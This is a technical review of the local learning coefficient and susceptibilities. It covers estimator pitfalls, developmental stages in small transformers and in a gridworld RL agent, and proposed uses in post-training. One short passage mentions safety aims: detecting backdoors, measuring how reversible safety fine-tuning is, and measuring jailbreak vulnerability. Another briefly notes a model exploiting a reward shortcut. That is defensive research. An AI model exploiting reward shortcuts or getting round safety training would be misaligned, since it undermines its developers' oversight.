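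The LLC measures complexity relative to the architecture. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-weight model that blends a simple function with a random lookup table. They raise the weight to the eighth power in the blend, which gives the simple function an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table an LLC of only 1/16. A low LLC therefore doesn't guarantee that the model computes something a person would call simple.

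Watanabe's original learning coefficient described the best solution available to a model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that training rarely finds that solution. The local version is therefore more practical.

### Two kinds of sudden change

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It spreads probability over all of them and updates it as examples arrive. After $n$ examples, the probability around a solution with average loss $L$ is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the free energy:

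$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

The first term grows faster than the second, so a low loss matters more, relative to a low LLC, as the amount of data increases. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and $\lambda=10$, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda=60$.

| Examples ($n$) | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,453 |
| 54,500 | 27,359 | 27,359 |
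| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,691 |

The simple solution has the lower free energy until $n$ passes about 54,500. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 125 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 54,000 examples and about 70 to 1 against it at 55,000. This abrupt switch is a Bayesian phase transition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar formula for reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss.

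Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient training keeps a single setting of the weights and changes it in small updates. Its training curves show the number of updates on the horizontal axis, rather than the number of examples used to form a posterior. A sudden change in such a curve is called a dynamical transition, and the free energy formula does not directly predict when one will happen.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two in a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. The network represents inputs as vectors in a plane, whose tips tend to settle into regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and a hexagon all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) and a higher LLC (8.5 against 7). The formula predicts the Bayesian transition from pentagon to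 hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they found it between 600 and 700.

In gradient training, the loss fell in steps and the estimated LLC rose at the same steps. But Chen and colleagues never saw a training run go from the pentagon to the hexagon. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two solutions are far apart or separated by a region of high loss. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian one, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed.

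### How to estimate the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander around $w^*$. It draws samples from the distribution

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the data, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\gamma$ is the localisation strength. The sampler starts at $w^*$. At each step it computes the gradient on a small batch, moves slightly downhill, adds a pull back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. This procedure is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). After discarding the early steps, the researcher averages the loss over the remaining ones and computes

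$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The two one-weight examples show why this works. With no pull towards $w^*$, a loss of $w^2$ averages $1/(2n\beta)$ under this distribution, so the estimate is 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ averages $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives an estimate of 1/4.

The result depends on several settings, including the inverse temperature $\beta$. Theory recommends $\beta=1/\log n$. With a million examples, this makes $n\beta$ about 72,000, and the loss term becomes so strong that the sampler needs tiny steps and very long chains. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues replaced $n$ with the batch size of 100, which gives $n\beta=21.7$. In principle the temperature should cancel out, but Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that it affects the estimates in a way nobody fully understands.

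If the localisation strength $\gamma$ is too low, the sampler can drift into a region where the loss is lower than at $w^*$, and the estimate may come out negative. If $\gamma$ is too high, the pull overwhelms the loss. For a one-weight loss of $cw^2$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{c\,n\beta}{c\,n\beta+\gamma/2}.$$

With the values Hoogland and colleagues list for their language model ($n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$), the estimated LLC is 0.02 for $c=0.1$, 0.15 for $c=1$ and 0.41 for $c=10$. The true LLC is 1/2 in all three cases. An estimated LLC can therefore rise simply because the loss has become steeper around the weights, even though steepness does not affect the true LLC.

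According to Lau and colleagues, step size is the sampler's most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler explores too little before its run ends and the estimate is too low; if they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared plain SGLD with a version that adjusts the step for each weight. The adjusted version gave steadier curves. When the steps were too large, it failed with numerical errors, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

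Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which exact values are known, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are known for transformers. The theory also doesn't cover most checkpoints from the middle of training, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum and these checkpoints usually aren't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when localisation was strong enough, and they describe why this happens as an open problem.

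Urdshals and colleagues ran an indirect check using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights increasingly coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding to stay within that limit, and the relation was almost linear over a selected range of checkpoints ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). This is encouraging, but both quantities mostly rise during training, which alone would make them correlate.

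### Five stages in each of two models

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two layers of attention and about 3 million parameters, and estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout training. They smoothed the LLC curve, measured its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary at each plateau, where the slope was zero or close to it. This criterion comes from the free energy picture, in which a learner stays near one solution for a while before moving to another.

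| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

The model's predictions came closest to pure bigram statistics (how often one token follows another) around the end of LM1. During LM2 it got much better at common sequences of three and four tokens, and removing its positional information began to hurt its performance. In LM3 and LM4 it built the circuit for continuing repeated sequences. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, formed first, followed by induction heads.

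The second model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the prompt |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from examples in the prompt |
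| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, and more weights collapse |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

Zero is the best prediction for a model that doesn't use the examples, because the hidden rules average to zero. During LR3 and LR4, many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero. As a result, the output no longer depended on many other parameters, which probably explains part of the fall in the LLC.

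Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in structure or behaviour during LM5 or LR5. They did find a structural change during LM3, but could not explain why the LLC fell while new structure was forming.

The main stages recurred in repeat training runs with five seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. This is better evidence of repeatability than most studies of post-training offer.

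### Following individual attention heads

A single number for the whole model can hide changes that happen in different parts at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces two refinements. A weight-refined LLC lets the sampler move only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. A data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training data. Researchers can combine the two. *Patterning* (2026) extends the idea with susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small change in the data.

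Wang and colleagues applied these measures to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the functional types that the researchers had identified separately. Heads that had memorised many token sequences ended with a higher LLC than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets.

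Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, the worst-affected predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters. This is one of the more convincing results in this literature because the LLC led to a prediction that a separate experiment could have contradicted.

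The refined measures also help explain LM3. Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler token sequences. During LM3, the values began to fall for the memorising heads in the first layer and rise for heads in the second. The second-layer values also fell in LM5, but much less. Drawing on these results and evidence from other methods, they concluded that the two layers had begun to work together on more complex sequences. The whole-model curve dipped by only 1.57 during this reorganisation, which involved many heads.

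### From a turning point to a new structure

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at pauses between changes, so a boundary need not involve anything abrupt. LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, as long as the three earlier stages together. Parts of the induction circuit also developed across the boundaries. The heads that later formed the circuit had begun to share information during LM2, before this showed in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM3 and LM4. The LLC stages therefore meet a weaker standard than strict representational stages, which require many features to change abruptly at about the same time.

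The LLC changed direction at only four of the eight stage boundaries, the ends of LM2, LM3, LR2 and LR4. At the other four, it kept moving in the same direction but slowed down. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that whether a slowdown counts as a boundary depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the cut-off for a slope that is nearly zero. They fixed these choices before dividing a run into stages automatically, but other reasonable choices could give a different number of stages.

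They also looked for structural changes after drawing the boundaries, and with enough metrics, almost any long interval will show some change. A useful control would be to divide the same runs at random points and check whether the resulting "stages" can be described equally well. The match at the end of LM1 would probably pass this test, because the bigram score reaches its minimum close to that boundary.

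An LLC curve can also bend for reasons other than a new structure. Lau and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with a higher learning rate had a lower LLC. They compared separate runs, but the result suggests that changing the learning rate within a run could also move the curve. The steepness of the loss landscape may also bend the curve, since the estimator is sensitive to it. Steepness probably doesn't explain every bend, because two standard measures of it revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model.

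In 2026 another researcher tested the inference more directly, in an informal forum write-up, on a small network much like that of Chen and colleagues. The test focused on a jump in the effective rank of the weights from about 1.8 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. But the features had appeared much earlier, at around step 700, so using the LLC signal at the jump to date their emergence would have put it too late.

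The same researcher then changed how often the inputs were active, so that the network kept just two features and no jump occurred. The LLC moved about three times as much over training as it had in the original setting, so a large movement of the LLC isn't enough to show that a circuit formed. The result is weaker evidence against the rule of Hoogland and colleagues, which uses plateaus rather than total movement. Some rise in the LLC was also expected, because the network still had to learn its two features.

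Critics have raised the broader objection that sudden changes may be happening all the time in different parts of a large model. Suppose 1,000 components each raise the LLC by 0.05 in a single jump, at times spread evenly over training. The total would rise by 50 in what looks like a straight line, with no plateau to mark a boundary. Stages would then exist only for individual components, and researchers would need a way to divide the model into the right components.

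Proponents accept this concern and offer refined LLCs in response. These work well for the two-layer model, where attention heads turned out to be meaningful units. In a larger model, the relevant unit might be a group of heads or a feature spread over several layers, and the refined LLC doesn't identify such units by itself.

The LLC curves of larger models are at least compatible with the objection. Urdshals and colleagues found that the LLC rose smoothly in Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more, but not in the three smallest. However, their first checkpoint was at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. By then, most of the window in which Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form was over, so the measurements largely missed the clearest candidate for a transition.

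Sceptics also point out that researchers could have found everything they found in the small transformers by testing the models' abilities directly. Proponents reply that the LLC shows when something is changing even if nobody knows which of thousands of possible metrics to check. They add that in 2023 they used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss hardly changes while the LLC falls.

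LR3 and LR4 fit that prediction well. Together they account for less than 5% of the total fall in the loss, while the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier rise. LM3 fits poorly, because the loss was falling about twice as fast per step as in LM4. The prediction also concerned the kind of stage rather than its timing. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far matched, after training, LLC changes to known events, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to forecast a transition.

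All of this evidence comes from models trained from scratch. More than half of the drop in the language model's loss came in the first 900 steps, as the model started from random weights and learned bigram statistics. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned bigrams and n-grams and formed induction heads, so none of these experiments shows the LLC marking a stage in post-training.

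## Learning coefficients in a reinforcement-learning agent

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC for models that learned to predict a fixed dataset. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset and so no prediction loss over one. In January 2026, Chris Elliott and colleagues extended the LLC to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* and tested it on a small agent that looks for cheese in a grid.

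### Regret in place of loss

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The episodes it learns from depend on its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. An agent's return is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If $R(w)$ is the average return with weights $w$, the regret is

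$$G(w)=R_{\max}-R(w).$$

In most of the gridworld experiments, reaching the cheese on move $T$ is worth $0.98^{T-1}$. An agent that takes 31 moves when 11 would be enough gets 0.55 instead of 0.82, a regret of 0.27.

The theory also needs a counterpart to the Bayesian posterior. The researchers borrow a principle from control theory, that the probability of a solution should fall exponentially with its cost:

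$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto \phi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the prior, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ episodes, and $G_n$ is the regret estimated from them. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced the episodes, so the estimate weights each episode by the probability that the candidate policy would produce it, divided by the probability under the policy that did.

The researchers prove that the free energy then has the same form as before, roughly $nG+\lambda\log n$, where $\lambda$ is now the LLC of the regret. The posterior switches from a simple policy to a complex one with lower regret at a critical number of episodes $n^*$, given by

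$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

The proof requires that no episode can have a higher total reward than the best achievable average from its starting position. This holds when actions have predictable results, but not in most environments that involve chance. For policies that are only locally optimal, such as those in the middle of training, the proof also needs a further condition that is not guaranteed.

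### Three phases in a gridworld

The grid has 11 by 11 open cells, with the agent (a mouse) in one and the cheese in another, which gives 14,520 starting positions. With probability $\alpha$ the cheese can be anywhere, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. The network has three convolutional blocks that process the grid as an image, two feedforward layers, and a policy layer that scores the four moves.

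At $\alpha=0.6$, training typically goes through three phases. The table gives the average estimated LLC in each phase over 25 seeds.

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, ignoring the grid | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

At each transition, regret drops sharply while the local learning coefficient jumps, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases". A phase 2 agent performs perfectly whenever the cheese is in the corner, so it would look fully trained in a test that used only those levels. On the full training mix, it misses the cheese in about 42% of levels.

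This is a better case for representational stages than any of the post-training studies provide. The learning rate and the mix of levels stay constant, so the recipe does not impose the boundaries. The researchers define the phases from the policy alone, and the LLC agrees with them. The timing is also regular. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.98 above), the number of updates before phase 2 is close to

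$$-180+688\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

with an error of at most 9.1% in the runs used to fit it. However, the researchers chose the settings for the LLC measurements to maximise the share of runs with two transitions. At $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.99$, agents go straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

The free energy formula does not predict this timing. The LLC gap between phases 1 and 2 is about 98. If the regret gap were 0.1, a Bayesian learner would switch after about 8,900 episodes, fewer than the 9,600 episodes in one of the agent's updates. The agent takes about 1,000 updates to switch. The researchers claim only qualitative agreement between the theory and ordinary training.

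### Measuring which starting positions matter

A refined LLC can show that a layer matters, but not in which situations. Susceptibilities can show this. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed them for language models, where they measure how a component responds when the training text shifts slightly towards, say, computer code or legal documents. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the gridworld paper, shifts the starting positions instead.

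A layer's susceptibility to position $s$ estimates how the layer's effective complexity would change if training started from $s$ slightly more often. In the paper's interpretation, a positive value means the layer would become more complex, and a negative value means it would become simpler.

Nobody has to retrain the agent to estimate this. The sampler that estimates the LLC already perturbs the weights, so it is enough to see which regrets rise together. Let $y$ be a sample in which only layer $C$ moves, $y'$ a sample in which every layer moves, $G_s$ the regret from position $s$ alone, and $\Delta G(y)$ the rise in overall regret. With bars for averages over samples, the estimated covariance is

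$$\hat\chi_C(s)=\overline{\Delta G(y)\,[G(y)-G_s(y)]}-\overline{\Delta G(y)}\;\cdot\;\overline{G(y')-G_s(y')}.$$

In phase 1, nearly all the variation in susceptibilities is in the later layers. The convolutional blocks account for only 1.2% of it, as one would expect of an agent that ignores the grid. The susceptibilities already separate positions where the agent can reach the cheese by moving up and left from positions where it cannot. Elliott and colleagues see this as latent knowledge of the environment, but it may just mean that small weight changes affect the regret mainly where the agent can earn a reward.

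Susceptibilities become about nine times larger when the agent enters phase 2, and the convolutional blocks dominate. The susceptibilities grow nearly fourfold again at the start of phase 3, when the LLC of every layer peaks. The positions where the corner-seeking agent used to fail then form a separate cluster with large positive values. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the agent now has two subroutines, a simple one inherited from phase 2 and a more complex one for the other positions.

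### Interventions and steering

In phase 1, a few positions with no reward stood out from the rest. In half of them, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese is just below the top-left corner. The others are the same arrangement with rows and columns swapped. A phase 1 agent ends up stuck in the corner, one accidental move from the cheese, which probably explains why these positions matter. There are about 20 of these positions, so they make up less than 0.1% of training episodes.

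When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, the share of runs that reached phase 3 fell from 91% to 67%. When they removed the matching positions around the opposite corner instead, 89% of runs still reached it. With at least 100 runs in each condition, this is strong evidence that susceptibilities can identify data that matters for a later phase before the agent's behaviour shows it.

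The researchers then tested whether differences in susceptibility correspond to differences in how the network computes. They used agents trained at $\alpha=1$, where the training data favour no direction. Even so, in 79% of runs, susceptibilities were clearly lower when the mouse was on one or two particular sides of the cheese. Reruns from the same initial weights favoured the same side, so the initial weights largely determine which side is favoured.

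The steering test moved a layer's original activation towards the one recorded with the cheese reflected to the other side of the mouse, until the agent's preferred move changed. A step of 1 replaces the original activation with the reflected one, so the preferred move should change somewhere between 0 and 1. At the second feedforward layer, the low-susceptibility directions needed a step 0.076 larger on average, and the difference had the expected sign in 76% of 79 runs. The difference was absent in the second convolutional block and slightly reversed in the first.

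The training data could also determine the favoured side. When 30% of episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, "right" became the only low-susceptibility direction in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% of runs under uniform training.

The estimator's formula suggests a simpler explanation than separate subroutines. Its last term includes the average regret from position $s$ when noise perturbs all the network's weights. This term probably dominates, because the second feedforward layer, which the researchers used to identify the clusters, contributes little to the LLC in phase 3. A low susceptibility would then mainly mean that the agent still does well from that position despite the noise. The steering test would show that the same positions are also robust to changes in the activations.

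This also weakens another of the paper's checks. Early in phase 3, susceptibilities had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.87 with the regret from each direction under weight noise, but the susceptibility formula already includes that regret.

### Runs that skip a phase

If agents keep a subroutine from phase 2, those that skipped phase 2 should differ from those that went through it. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, 79 of 104 runs visited phase 2 and 25 went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. A phase 2 agent already handles positions below and to the right of the cheese perfectly. At the end of training, these positions stood out more in the runs that had visited phase 2 ($p\approx0.0002$).

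However, the runs that had visited phase 2 also tended to enter phase 3 later. When Elliott and colleagues compared the runs, each 6,000 steps after it entered phase 3, the two groups no longer differed significantly ($p=0.15$), although a weak correlation with time spent in phase 2 remained.

Steering gave the opposite of the predicted result. The difference between directions was larger in the runs that had skipped phase 2 (0.19 versus 0.11 on entering phase 3, and 0.30 versus 0.18 at the end). The researchers acknowledge that the clusters may be a temporary effect of a recent transition. If so, two checkpoints from the same training step can differ internally just because one run went through its last transition more recently.

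### Internal change after behaviour settles

During phase 3 the agent's policy barely changes and its regret is almost flat, but the LLC keeps falling. The table compares the last phase 3 checkpoint with the first. The Hessian trace is the total curvature of the regret around the agent's weights.

| $\alpha$ | Runs where LLC fell | Median LLC, last ÷ first | Runs where Hessian trace fell | Median trace, last ÷ first |
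|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 of 30 | 0.52 | 16 of 30 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 29 of 30 | 0.36 | 19 of 30 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 28 of 28 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 | 0.43 |

The distance between the susceptibility clusters also shrank, as did the differences in regret between directions under weight noise. Elliott and colleagues call this a coordinated simplification, in which training removes the distinction between the two subroutines. The Hessian trace fits that description less well, since it fell in barely half the runs at $\alpha=0.5$. The runs with the largest falls in LLC did not reliably have the largest falls in curvature, which is some evidence that curvature alone does not explain the fall in LLC.

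The size of the estimates is another reason for caution about "simplification". In one representative run, the LLC was 475 at the start of phase 3. Because the researchers set the sampler's $n\beta$ to 1,000, this means that the sampled networks had an average regret 0.475 higher than the agent's. By a rough calculation, a phase 2 agent's regret on the same levels is only about 0.37. The sampler was therefore disturbing the agent enough to make it worse than it had been a phase earlier, so it was not confined to the immediate neighbourhood that the LLC is meant to describe. The falling estimate directly shows only that the agent becomes much harder to disrupt.

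Growing confidence could produce this effect without any reorganisation. Suppose the agent chooses between a right and a wrong move, and the right one scores 3 points higher. If a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, the agent errs 4.7% of the time. Noise that reduces the lead by one point raises this to 11.9%. If further training increases the lead to 6 points, the same noise raises the error rate only from 0.2% to 0.7%. The agent prefers the same move throughout, but the increase in its error rate is about 17 times smaller after the further training.

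The steering results also show that part of the internal asymmetry remained after susceptibilities had mostly stopped detecting it. By the end of training at $\alpha=1$, susceptibilities singled out particular directions in only 2 of 97 runs, but the directions they had singled out early in phase 3 were still harder to steer, by 0.127 on average.

There is therefore strong evidence that the agent keeps changing internally, though the nature of the change is unclear. The change is long and gradual, unlike the abrupt transitions that came before it. In ten runs at $\alpha=0.6$, the rank correlation between the LLC and the training step within phase 3 averaged −0.99, so the LLC fell almost steadily.

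### The proposed extension to RLHF

Elliott and colleagues propose applying susceptibilities to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt would replace the starting position, the response would be the action, and the reward model would supply the return. Researchers could then shift the mix of prompts, or the rewards for particular prompts, and measure how each component responds.

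Researchers could also study the reward model itself to find which features of the preference data it treats alike. Reward models tend to favour simple features such as long answers and lists. One possible explanation from the theory is that a simpler solution can be favoured when data are limited. Eventually, researchers might use susceptibilities to choose training data that produce a desired behaviour, but an informal attempt at this in the gridworld gave no clear result.

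The proposal does not discuss the reference model, the frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from that copy. Regret would have to include the penalty. If the penalty has weight $\kappa$ and the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, the best policy is

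$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\kappa},$$

and, if the model can represent this policy, its regret is

$$G(w)=\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\Vert\,\pi^*),$$

averaged over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference model therefore helps to define which policy is optimal, and the LLC would depend on it as well as on the reward.

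The existing proof does not cover this case because it assumes an episode's loss is fixed, whereas the penalty depends on the policy's current probabilities. It may be possible to extend the proof, since Watanabe's original theory also deals with a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lambert notes that developers often dropped the penalty when training reasoning models, so the simpler regret fits some of that training better.

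Nobody knows the best achievable reward for a language model, but the estimators use only differences in regret, so $R_{\max}$ cancels out. The amount of computation is a more serious problem. For a language model, each sample would require generating full responses, whereas susceptibilities based on next-token loss only require running the model over existing text. Even in the gridworld, where regret can be calculated exactly, sampling took about 9,000 GPU-hours, compared with 3,000 for training the agents. Elliott and colleagues suggest substitutes for regret that need less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward.

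They also acknowledge that they did not systematically test how the clusters depend on the sampler's settings. They could test every starting position in the gridworld, but researchers studying language models can sample only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

### From a small agent to a language model

The gridworld result shows that a flat reward curve is weak evidence that a model has stopped changing internally, so developers should be cautious about assuming that internal measurements from the start of a plateau still hold at the end. It is much less clear that language models go through similar stages in post-training.

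Like the small transformers, the agent starts from random weights, and much of the rise in its LLC comes as the convolutional blocks learn to process the grid. The transition from phase 2 to phase 3 is the closest parallel to post-training, because the agent can already process the grid and is learning a better goal, but even then the LLC more than doubles.

The intermediate phases also depend on a shortcut, heading for the corner, which earns reward often enough to be worth learning. At $\alpha=1$, this shortcut has no special value, and agents skip these phases. Rewards for language models also allow shortcuts, such as the answer wrapper that Du and colleagues' model learned to use. But a language model trains on many kinds of problems at once, so separate jumps could again merge into a smooth curve.

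Repeated runs may also be harder to interpret. Each gridworld update averages over about 600,000 moves, which leaves little randomness, and this may be why the initial weights influenced the agent's internal asymmetries so much. Post-training runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so they could agree because of that model's peculiarities even if post-training has no general order of development. Repeating the post-training on models pretrained from different seeds would help separate the two explanations.

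## Measuring features and learning coefficients in the same post-training run

In the gridworld, the LLC showed that the agent kept changing after its behaviour had settled, but not what was changing. Dictionaries identify the features that change but miss anything they fail to reconstruct. Using both methods on the same post-training run of a language model is an obvious next step, but no published study appears to have done so.

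Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, hoped in early 2025 to use refined LLCs to detect backdoors and to measure how easily safety fine-tuning can be reversed and how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training). It aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. No LLC curve over a safety fine-tuning run seems to have followed. Researchers from Timaeus have since joined Resolution, a larger nonprofit that mentions changes to post-training as a near-term use of a better theory of deep learning.

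In the closest result so far, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to make a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B less biased towards long, heavily formatted answers. They used susceptibilities to estimate how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on a benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part of the benchmark, where the worse answer is longer or more formatted. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, where the better answer is longer or more formatted.

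So this kind of sampling can give useful results on a 9-billion-parameter model in post-training. But Wang and colleagues sampled only at the final checkpoint, so their results don't show timing. They compare their method with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features from a sparse autoencoder and raised accuracy on the hard part by up to 13.2 points. Researchers have therefore applied both approaches to the same bias, but in different models and without tracking either measure over training.

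*Less is More* (2025) tracks a geometric measure, local intrinsic dimension, through fine-tuning. This is roughly the number of directions in which a model's activations vary around a given point, and it fell in every layer on the fine-tuning data. Unlike the learning coefficient, it describes the activations rather than the loss landscape.

### Which loss to use

An LLC estimate depends on which loss is used, and post-training involves several. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the model's general ability to predict text if the pretraining loss is used, or its ability to perform the new task if the fine-tuning loss is used. These two values can move in opposite directions, so "the LLC of the checkpoint" is ambiguous unless the loss is specified.

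SFT and DPO both have a loss on fixed data, which the estimator can use directly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model is harder, because the regret depends on responses that the current model generates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) suggests a way around this. Under suitable conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to imitating an ideal policy, the reference model reweighted by reward. Researchers could sample responses $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to a prompt $x$ from the reference model once, and then use the loss

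$$L(w)=-\sum_j q_j\log\pi_w(y_j\mid x),\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{r_j/\kappa}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\kappa}},$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for response $j$ and $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\kappa=0.1$ and only right answers earn a reward of 1, each right answer counts about 22,000 times as much as a wrong one. The loss is then almost the same as SFT on the reference model's own right answers. If none of the sampled answers is right, they all count equally, and the prompt only measures closeness to the reference model.

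This loss and the regret have the same minimum if the model can represent the ideal policy. But they can have different shapes away from that minimum, so an LLC curve for the middle of training may depend on which one the researchers use.

### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

At the start of fine-tuning, the model is on a slope of the new loss. The sampler drifts downhill, which pushes the estimate below zero. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient $\nabla L$, the estimate is

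$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

Curvature adds a positive amount to the estimated LLC. With the settings of Wang and colleagues ($n\beta=300$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$), a gradient of length 5 contributes −45 and a gradient of length 1 contributes −1.8. If the gradient's length shrinks from 5 to 1 over the first few updates, the estimate rises by about 43 even if nothing else about the loss changes.

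The pretraining loss has the reverse problem. A pretrained model is usually near a minimum of that loss, and fine-tuning moves it away, so the gradient grows and the estimate falls. A turning point that appears at the same step under both losses is therefore harder to dismiss than one that appears under only one. Researchers should also report the gradient norm at every checkpoint, which takes little extra computation.

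The usual remedies for negative estimates work less well here. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards the checkpoint, but these can all bias the estimate. Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the checkpoint. If the checkpoint sits on a slope in the loss, nearly every chain would fail that test, and the few that passed would be unrepresentative. It would be better to plot the running estimate for each chain, as Hoogland and colleagues do, and to mark as unmeasurable the checkpoints where the estimate never levels off.

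### Low-rank adapters

Many post-training experiments use LoRA to save memory. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that the number of trainable parameters in a LoRA model does not determine its complexity, because the geometry changes with the rank of the correction $BA$.

Suppose a rank-1 adapter is applied to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, and the loss rises quadratically as the matrix moves away from its best value. If the original matrix is already the best one, $B$ must stay at zero but $A$ can be anything. Only the 1,000 entries of $B$ affect the loss, and the LLC is half that number, 500. If the best correction is not zero, $B$ and $A$ must both be right, except that one can grow while the other shrinks. Then 1,999 directions affect the loss, and the LLC is 999.5. An LLC estimated over the adapter's weights could therefore roughly double as the adapter moves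 away from zero, whatever the model is learning.

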